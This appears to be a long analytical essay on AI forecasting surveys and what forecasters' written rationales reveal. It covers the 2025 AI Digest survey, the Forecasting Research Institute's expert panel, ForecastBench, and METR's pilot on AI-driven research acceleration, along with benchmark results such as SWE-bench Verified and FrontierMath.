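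When people forecast also affected their rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3. An organiser who looked only at the overall ranking would underrate him.

### Why Cybench forecasts were too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. After reading their comments on Cybench, Epoch AI's analyst guessed at two main reasons the forecasts missed by 20 points. Some people had called the tasks hard without extending the past trend in scores, much as Lifland did with MATH in 2021. The analyst couldn't see how they got from "hard" to a particular score.

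Other respondents expected AI companies to keep high scores to themselves. A high score on a hacking test suggests that a model could help with cyberattacks, which would put its developer under more scrutiny. This argument is about which scores get published, so a forecaster could make it while believing that the best system could score 80%. Someone who saw only the forecast of 62% would take it for an opinion about how good AI systems would be at hacking.

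The argument held up for a while. By May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, although OpenAI had reported results on its own hacking tests. But a developer, Anthropic, produced the score that settled the question. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks, and its Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them (82%).

Respondents couldn't mention a third cause in their comments because they didn't know about it. The organisers had given the existing record as 35%, when it was 45%. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the stated record. Adding 27 points to the true record gives 72%, which would have halved the miss. A forecaster who thought in multiples would have come closer, because 62 is 1.77 times 35, and 1.77 times 45 is about 80. The wrong baseline could therefore account for anywhere from half to nearly all of the miss, depending on how people reached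 their numbers.

Epoch AI doesn't compare the Cybench forecasts of people who made the withholding argument with everyone else's, which would help show how much the argument mattered. It did check a possible explanation for forecasts in another part of the survey, where respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave only 30% to a "high" rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI did assign. The analyst thought it more likely that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people with little training in biology than that they had expected OpenAI to understate the risk. OpenAI had the same motive to understate the risks from cyberattacks and autonomy, where respondents correctly thought a higher rating more likely than not.

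### RE-Bench, OSWorld and a forecast by the analyst

Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores that seemed to be impossible. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum for each of the seven problems and got

$$\frac{1.36+2.53+1.25+1.81+2.51+1.80+1.48}{7} = 1.82.$$

The comments led the analyst to suspect that people who forecast more than this hadn't considered the maximum at all. But the figure isn't a firm limit, because Binksmith and colleagues presented the seven estimates as what a person could reach in a week, and put the maximum with no time limit at around 2.0. A forecast of 1.9 was therefore very optimistic but possible. The comments are better evidence than the numbers that these forecasters hadn't considered the maximum, because someone who disputed it would probably have mentioned it.

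The RE-Bench comments also differed in quality. People who forecast 1.2 or more argued that developers would optimise for this kind of task, that reasoning models suited it, and that a system could quickly check whether a change had helped. People who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one wrote "this was a naive guess". The forecasts in between were closest to the result. Most of the people who made them extrapolated from past rates of improvement, but the analyst couldn't always tell which data they had used. The result is approximate because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and stronger models may not have been tested.

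The comments on OSWorld revealed a disagreement that someone could have settled at the time. Optimists thought more engineering work would remove the obstacles. Pessimists thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, which was difficult for language models. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people probably knew this in 2024. But the organisers' background notes listed a way of taking the test that used only a text description of the screen, and a reply to a pessimist's comment could have pointed this out.

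The analyst also criticised a forecast of their own. In May 2025 they had expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could solve both kinds would score about 75%. The result was 40.7%. In retrospect the analyst thought these levels were a poor guide to what AI systems can solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument. They had also given too much weight to o3's score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%, and the organisers used Epoch AI's numbers to settle the question.

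### SWE-bench Verified and the faulty problems

Forecasters overestimated the top SWE-bench Verified score, with a median of 88% against a result of 80.9%. Some thought the benchmark's tasks especially suited reasoning models. Others noted that developers worked directly on raising this score, which Anthropic often put first in its announcements. Another argument was that the record was already 72%, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly from there until they level off, in this case near 90%.

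The best eligible score had reached 62% in December. Some of the people with lower forecasts had started from 55%, because the organisers didn't update the background figures until several weeks into the survey. Others had started from 72%, which was o3's reported score and which the organisers had refused to count. Only the comments show that the two groups started from different scores.

Epoch AI's analyst thought the optimists' arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 81%. The analyst doubted that faulty problems, which can reject correct answers, were the cause. Previous analyses, including one in which Epoch AI called the error rate "relatively low", had put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%. The many models Epoch AI had run had also solved 87% of the problems collectively, though no single model had solved that many. The analyst suggested that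 the models might simply have fallen short, or that the result was chance, and advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives strong evidence against this diagnosis. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In almost a fifth, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

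That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. A system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the 2025 record. On these figures, faulty problems could easily have held the score down.

A model can exceed this limit, because it can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had classed as almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, that model's limit would have been about 90%. Memorization also weakens Epoch AI's second reason for doubt, since a problem that some model has solved may still be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited that benchmark in a similar way.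 Leading models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The audit makes the forecasters who expected scores to level off look better than they did from their numbers alone. Suppose one of them had written, "Models will solve nearly everything that can be solved, which is about 90%, so I say 88%." A reader could now replace 90% with 83.6% and get about 82%, a point from the result. The audit would give no similar reason to trust a forecaster who reached 88% by adding 16 points to o3's score.

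The mistake about the test also affects conclusions about AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks a detailed scenario that the group published in April 2025. It calls progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow" and cites the survey's overestimate as a parallel. Faulty problems in the test account for some of that slowness. But the scenario predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. That was still 9 points below the limit that the faulty problems imply, so they can't explain the miss as easily.

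### A revenue question that people may have misread

Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's analyst counted the comments on that question. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned over the whole year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

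Respondents might have thought that they were forecasting the whole year's revenue instead of annualised revenue. Of the 33 who left a comment, 9 referred explicitly to annualised revenue, 2 clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell, with phrases such as "extrapolate previous trends". The analyst took this as weak evidence that most people had read the question correctly, but it is very weak, because two thirds of the comments support neither reading.

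Even a clear comment might have misled the analyst. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question in this way. Her forecast of about $17 billion was close to the three companies' total revenue for 2025, which seemed to explain the error. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' baseline by a growth factor. The baseline was an annualised figure, so her forecast was too, however she had read the question. The comment "I took this to mean full-year revenue" would have been true but would have pointed to the wrong cause. A comment giving her calculation, such as "last year's figure times 3.5", would have been more useful.

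The baseline of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many commenters mentioned growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected baseline. But the median forecast was 3.4 times the stated baseline, so these commenters can't have been typical of everyone who answered. Growth of 3.4 times from the corrected baseline gives about $21.8 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual result. The rest of the gap came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

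### The optional ranges

More people added a range than a comment. Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid 80% interval.

| Question | People who answered | Share giving a valid 80% interval | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 39% | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 39% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 38% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 36% | 85.8% |
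| FrontierMath | 353 | 37% | 76.5% |
| Company revenue | 317 | 35% | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what a well-calibrated group would achieve and much better than Carlini's overconfident respondents did. But these are only five results from one year, and progress in AI tends to move all five scores together, so a faster or slower year could have pushed several results out of people's ranges at once. The OSWorld figure may also date from before Epoch AI corrected the result.

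The median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, but the miss looks less serious because 70% of the people who gave an interval had allowed for the actual score of 82%. On revenue, more than 40% had ruled out the result, and the group was both wrong and overconfident.

### How much a few dozen comments can support

The 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts were about a tenth of those who answered the question. Because they chose to write, they may have thought harder than the rest or held stronger opinions. Requiring comments would have drawn explanations from the others too, though it might have brought in more naive guesses. Organisers also offered the same questions on a general forecasting site, in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, but only three to five people had answered each of the listed questions there, and none had commented.

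One analyst read the comments after learning the results. Someone who knows that the Cybench forecasts were too low will look for reasons people forecast low scores, and the withholding argument is one. If developers had withheld their results and the year had ended at 62%, the same comments would have looked shrewd. Organisers could reduce this problem by having two people sort the comments by argument before the results come in, then comparing how accurate the forecasts in each group were.

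Epoch AI made one such comparison, using a background question instead of the comments. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, averaging +0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The analyst also noted that two people can make the same benchmark forecasts and still disagree about when such machines will arrive, if one of them thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work.

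People who expected human-level machines later than others did forecast the benchmarks just as well, which is a reason for caution about an inference the AI Futures Project drew from the survey. The group noted that since forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level machines was 2030, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for 2030. But benchmark scores can't show whose date is right when forecasters disagree about what high scores mean.

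### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions, again all optional, cover benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. The organisers will resolve them by where things stand at the end of December, so the forecasts have no final grades yet.

Two of the new questions concern trends or combined measures, which don't stop moving when a single test saturates. One is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks. Under the rules, if Epoch AI changes its method, the resolver will use the latest official scores and may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies the question to a prediction market, where traders' median fell between 170 and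 175. The other concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median was between 3.5 and 4 months. The odds in these markets don't show the traders' reasoning.

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 with some of her reasoning. She expected the Epoch index to rise from 154 to 169, and calculated that this implied a score of about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. She lowered that forecast to about 80% because progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum. The score had reached 94% by September. Anyone can check at the end of the year whether the index rose faster than she expected. If it didn't, her mistake was in converting the index to a FrontierMath score or in how much she allowed for slowing.

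### Todd's comparison of forecasters

The 2025 respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but they were unusually optimistic about AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025, compared how well superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders had predicted progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

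The largest errors were in programming and mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Todd had forecast 23% for 2026, but the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

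The ranking doesn't hold on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters predicted the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median was 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. According to Todd, AI had reached 3 hours in April. The survey opened on 20 April and listed the record as 1.5 hours. METR didn't publish its newer measurements until 8 May, so many respondents probably started from a figure about half as high as the new one.

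AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

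Todd was one participant and chose which questions to compare, and several of them remain open until the end of the year. He also seems to have made an error in describing his FrontierMath forecast. He gives it as 32% for the end of 2026 and calls it more optimistic than most, but the panel's median for the end of 2025 was already 31%, so he may have meant 2025.

He also explained why he had underestimated progress. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He had also thought about gains in points instead of multiples. If scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark that went from 2% to 4% should take the same time to go from 10% to 20%, while someone counting points would expect it to reach only 12%. This rule fails at high scores, because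 a score of 60% can't double. A forecaster who uses it also needs to assume where the slowing starts, and on SWE-bench Verified that point depended on the number of faulty problems, which nobody had yet counted.

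## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: explanations collected from hundreds of experts

Unlike the organisers of the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asks everyone on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to explain every forecast in writing. It has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three surveys.

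### Who answers, and what they must write

The 339 experts are 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they listed highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. They also asked each person they invited to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the main lists completed a survey.

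So few people accepted that the panel could easily differ from those invited. Of those who took part, 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, the medians barely changed, so imbalances in the traits they could measure probably had little effect. But people willing to forecast AI every month may still hold unusual views about it, even compared with others of the same age, profession and affiliation.

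Each survey has five or six questions. For the one on FrontierMath, panelists gave a median and quartiles for each of three dates, nine numbers in all, by typing them or dragging points on a chart. They could see background information, the record at the time (19%) and the rules for resolution. They then explained their forecast in plain text.

Experts receive about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The institute scores each quartile with a rule that charges more for errors in one direction than in the other. If a forecaster gives $f$ as the value for percentile $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

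$$L_q(f,y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-f) & \text{if } y\ge f,\\ (1-q)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y<f.\end{cases}$$

For the lower quartile, $q$ is 0.25. Raising the forecast by one point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.25 if the outcome falls above it. These effects cancel on average when the chance of an outcome below the forecast is 25%, so forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the lower quartile they actually believe.

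Nobody has a comparable rule for explanations. Human judges and language models grade the rationales in each survey, and the institute gives prizes for the best. It keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't write to suit them, so readers don't know whether the prizes go to people who describe how they reached a number or to people who argue well for it.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes a question. The average expert rationale had 92 words, which is enough to make one or two arguments but not to explain nine numbers. Superforecasters took 90 minutes, and 47% of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The total of 1.7 million words is mostly due to the size of the public group, which wrote about 1.1 million of them. The experts wrote about 460,000 words, or roughly 5,000 rationales.

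The panel has no teams or discussion, because debate had settled few disagreements in the institute's persuasion tournament. Panelists therefore write without reading one another's arguments, but nobody asks them to clarify vague phrases. Murphy and colleagues removed people only if they averaged both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than 10 words per rationale. They didn't use speed alone because some panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. The rule removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public.

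### How the institute sorted the rationales

The rationales total 1.7 million words, which would take one person about three working weeks to read at an ordinary speed. For each question, Murphy and colleagues summarized them by comparing the rationales of people who gave high forecasts with those of people who gave low ones, listing the arguments common in each group, and adding quotations.

The most detailed example is a question about whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the forecasts for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%.

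| Topic | Common among high forecasters | Common among low forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive said in January 2025 that it was close to solving one | Ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk |
| Past record | Rarely discussed it, or said AI changes everything | People had solved one problem in 25 years |
| Prize rules | No common argument listed | At least two years must pass between publication and the award |
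| "Substantially assist" | Any meaningful speeding up of research counts | People must have been unlikely to find the solution without AI |
| Current AI methods | Gradual improvement will be enough, with specialised tools | The problems need ideas that current systems cannot produce |

The fourth row concerns the meaning of the question. Two forecasters could agree about everything AI will do in mathematics and still give very different forecasts because one has a stricter idea of what counts as assistance. The prize rules also have little to do with AI's ability, but if the question requires an award, a correct proof published in 2029 would come too late for the 2030 deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panelist explains his answer to this question much more fully.

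The remark about DeepMind was the most common reason for a high forecast, so dozens of forecasts that look independent may rest partly on one executive's comment in an interview. He expected a result within "the next year or year and a half", so readers of the rationales could check by July 2026 whether he was right.

It is harder to judge how well the summaries represent the rationales. Where Murphy and colleagues introduce their analyses, they don't give the cutoff between high and low forecasts or count how many people made each argument, and instead use phrases such as "many" and "a significant minority". They also don't name the person or model that read the rationales there, and the language models that help to judge the prizes have a separate task. A reader therefore can't tell whether an argument came from 20 experts or 120, or whether a second reader would have sorted the rationales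 in the same way.

Comparing high forecasts with low ones also leaves out the people in the middle. Ruth, with her trend line, and Omar, with his training method, both said 50%, so neither would have been in either group. The panel's fourth survey has a real case like theirs. The median expert expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists who agreed about the general direction disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some thought that high valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. A fall in share prices would support the first view and weaken the second, even if both groups had given the same forecast.

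Murphy and colleagues checked some of the facts that panelists cited. One expert wrote that FrontierMath scores had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months. A footnote gives the actual rise, from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, which is closer to 4 points every two months. Another expert claimed that a quarter of American adults go to therapy. Murphy and colleagues traced this to a survey in which 23% had received counselling, medication for their mental health, or both.

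The organisers made mistakes too. Besides the outdated baseline for AI-assisted work, they gave panelists the wrong total for blue-collar jobs in 2024, 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. That total implied 11% growth in a year, although the same page gave the correct rate, 2.67%. The mistake didn't affect a panelist who wrote "I continued last year's 2.7%", but we can't tell whether it affected one who gave only a number.

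The institute has also turned panelists' text into new questions. In the first survey, it asked an open-ended question about the main cognitive limitations of AI. Staff reduced the answers to seven, including made-up facts, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second survey, they asked what percentage of the panel's experts would call each one a serious limitation by the end of 2030. This gives each limitation a number, which the summaries of high and low forecasts lack, but the number is a forecast of experts' opinions.

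### The FrontierMath arguments and the results

Experts who gave high forecasts for FrontierMath pointed to the recent trend, the short time developers had spent on reasoning models, and the gains from letting a model compute for longer on each problem. Some added that companies would keep investing in mathematics because it is useful for research and brings them prestige. Experts who gave low forecasts commonly thought that scores were approaching the flat part of an S-shaped curve and that "the fastest . . . progress is behind us". Many also doubted that extra computing could overcome basic limits in how the models work.

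The first deadline for this question was 1 January 2026. The result, 40.7%, was almost 10 points above the median expert's forecast and above the middle half of the experts' medians, though just below the typical expert's own upper quartile of 41.3%. The expert who cited a gain of about 5 points every couple of months had overstated the past rate, but extrapolating at that rate from 19% in mid-April 2025 gives about 40% by the end of the year, close to the actual result.

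The low forecasters' argument had looked better in November. The top score had reached 29% in August and was still there when the white paper came out on 10 November. It then rose by almost 12 points in seven weeks. As with Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark, a slightly earlier deadline would have favoured the lower forecasts.

Later results have gone strongly against the idea that the fastest progress was over. The record of 94% in September 2026 was above the typical expert's upper quartile for the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. The question is about the problems as they stood in April 2025, so a score on a revised set would not settle it. But a correction would have to be very large to bring the record into line with the forecasts.

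Murphy and colleagues plan to rank individual panelists as more questions resolve, then see what the most accurate ones believe about the distant future. This may not reveal much, because the institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs among participants in the persuasion tournament. Murphy and colleagues also matched 832 members of the public to their scores on 24 earlier questions, on subjects such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half of this group did not differ significantly from the less accurate half on 50% of the AI forecasts. On the rest, the more accurate half expected less progress slightly more often than more progress. But people who forecast monthly temperatures well may have no special knowledge of AI. Accuracy on FrontierMath would be a better guide, though a panelist could achieve it by trusting a trend or by understanding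 the models, and only the rationale would help to show which.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and a test of 15 problems

The fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The site changes its problems regularly, and later models may do worse on newer sets. But because the question asks for the best score, the 2026 result must be at least 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

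A reader who commented on the announcement thought the jump was less impressive than it looked. By the reader's account, the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 points. When the institute asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no model had solved before.

On these figures, the median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems out of 15. If the best model solved 2 in 15 problems of this kind on average, it would still solve 5 or more about 4% of the time, by luck of which problems appeared. With ten independent chances, from different models or problem sets, a score of 33% or more would turn up about a third of the time. The chances are not fully independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The calculation still shows why a forecast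 of a record should be higher than a forecast of a typical score, especially on a short test.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss. Todd reported a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The reader's caution about GPT-5.2 was sensible but didn't justify forecasts as low as the median expert's.

The panel's rationales could show whether the experts considered the size of the test. One expert might have written, "The best models solve one problem in 15, and I expect them to solve two." Another might have forecast 14% because they believed that hard programming contests need a kind of planning that models lack. The first expert should change their forecast on learning that a record needs only one lucky set, while the second would want to see which problems GPT-5.2 had solved. The institute's announcement gives no reasons for the programming forecasts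 and refers readers to a longer report for its analysis of the rationales. The only sign of disagreement in the announcement is that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. It would have been useful to know their reasons and their median date for a record that high.

### ForecastBench and the reasons behind 2028

The fifth survey asked panelists about ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark comparing AI systems' forecasts with those of a group of superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute announced that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or the median member of the public (2033).

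Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the announcement had left out an important passage. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. The full report explained that many panelists thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data and weak at geopolitical judgement. Others warned that the benchmark's design favoured AI. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters were among those who gave this warning most explicitly.

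They gave several reasons for it in their rationales. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty before it can compare them. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which a computer can look up in bulk. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". That argument is sound in principle, since if 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

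A superforecaster who gave 2028 for this reason was predicting a lucky result rather than an AI with better judgement. They could answer 2028 for the benchmark and 2040 for forecasting in general without contradiction. Others took the benchmark more seriously. One wrote that beating the superforecasters' median was a much higher bar than being competitive, and that the last improvements would be "brutally hard" for AI.

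The objection has merit, though the announcement did mention that "the significance of that achievement is debated". The sentence about bullish superforecasters was accurate about the date but misleading about what many of them thought the date meant. Good Judgment's selection quotes only a handful of superforecasters and doesn't report how many others shared their doubts, so we can't tell whether most of the forecasters behind the median of 2028 thought the test was flawed.

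In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute returned to the comparison in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It calculated that if the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figures were 15% and 16% for two xAI systems and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy by the usual 5% standard, but they don't prove it, because a small real gap could produce the same figures. The institute described the results as closer to parity than to AI being better.

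This is a year and a half before the start of 2028, the earliest of the three forecasts. But parity doesn't settle the panel's question, which was when AI would beat the benchmark. With the rationales, we can say more about which parts of the superforecasters' reasoning have held up.

Events happened in the order that the worry about data implied. In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions that the institute generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. By July, Cassi AI's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often need a judgement about a one-off event. Good Judgment had written that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on those questions, a gap that closed within months. However, the market questions are a weaker test of judgement than they seem, because a system can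 do well by staying close to the market price that ForecastBench supplies.

In the preliminary results, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the automatically generated questions. These submissions are related (three came from the same company), so they aren't 17 independent results, but a single fluke wouldn't produce them. Luck now looks like a poor explanation for these rankings, and the warning that the last improvements would be very hard also looks doubtful.

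The concern about the 2024 forecasts has become more serious with time. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. If the superforecasters comfortably beat the AI systems on the same questions, the panelists who distrusted the baseline will have been right.

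Cassi AI's system also uses written reasoning. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

### METR's pilot: what a threefold acceleration meant

In 2025, the same institute worked with METR on a small pilot with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. METR wanted to know how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold once AI systems could do AI research. The participants' reasons revealed a problem with a definition.

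METR measured "three times faster" in effective compute, which combines increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. The increase in effective compute between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power, without changing its algorithms, to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

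The formal question was how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. This is a demanding condition because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years. A threefold acceleration would then mean growing a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold each year. Someone who took "three times faster" to mean 30-fold growth a year would expect only a 900-fold rise in two years, about a thousandth of the growth required.

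METR's shorter description also used a different reference period. It described each year as containing as much progress as the previous three, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. If progress was faster in those years than between 2018 and 2024, a forecaster who kept the short version in mind would be considering a faster rate of progress than the full question described.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked what chance they would give it if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. Such a result is a crux for the superforecasters because it would more than double their estimate and nearly remove the disagreement.

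The experts' forecasts barely moved, which is odd. If a threefold acceleration could happen only after such a research success, the unconditional probability would equal the conditional one times the chance of success. The experts' medians would then imply a 98% chance of success (20 divided by 20.5), and the superforecasters' would imply 44%. Few people would be 98% sure. Some experts may have expected acceleration by another route, or the two medians may come from different people, a serious possibility with only eight experts. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

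The participants' rationales were more helpful on what acceleration would mean. METR found that the experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. However, the definition is based only on effective compute and does not specify what AI would be able to do.

This matters for the pilot's other questions, about whether a threefold acceleration would lead to events such as a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for all four extreme events, and the experts' was above 18%. Asking both groups to assume the acceleration raised their estimates but did not close the gap. Part of the gap could exist because the groups imagined different worlds when they read the same condition. The superforecasters also had substantive objections, including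 physical limits on energy supply and the likelihood that people would intervene, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The institute could have measured how much the definition contributed by asking everyone how likely general intelligence would be if the acceleration happened.

Participants could also agree for incompatible reasons. Two thought AI would probably score 1.4 on RE-Bench. One thought superhuman programming was the baseline scenario. The other expected developers to train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, and likened it to teaching pupils to pass an exam without giving them wider skills. If AI reached that score, only the first participant would take it as a sign that AI could speed up AI research. This may be part of why METR found RE-Bench scores uninformative about acceleration. Another reason was that many participants expected AI to saturate the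 test by 2027 anyway.

METR warned that the sample was small and that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes the medians fragile. It recommended exploring the disagreement further before running a larger survey.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

A similar problem affected one of the panel's most prominent results. In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months. They reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

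The survey had asked something else: what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Readers on an online forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Consider two panelists who both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. One thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that 95% of the panel will call it rapid, and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% will. The average of these is

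$$0.2\times95\%+0.8\times5\% = 23\%.$$

The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid because people have different standards. The first gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance of being the best match, and the second gives it almost none.

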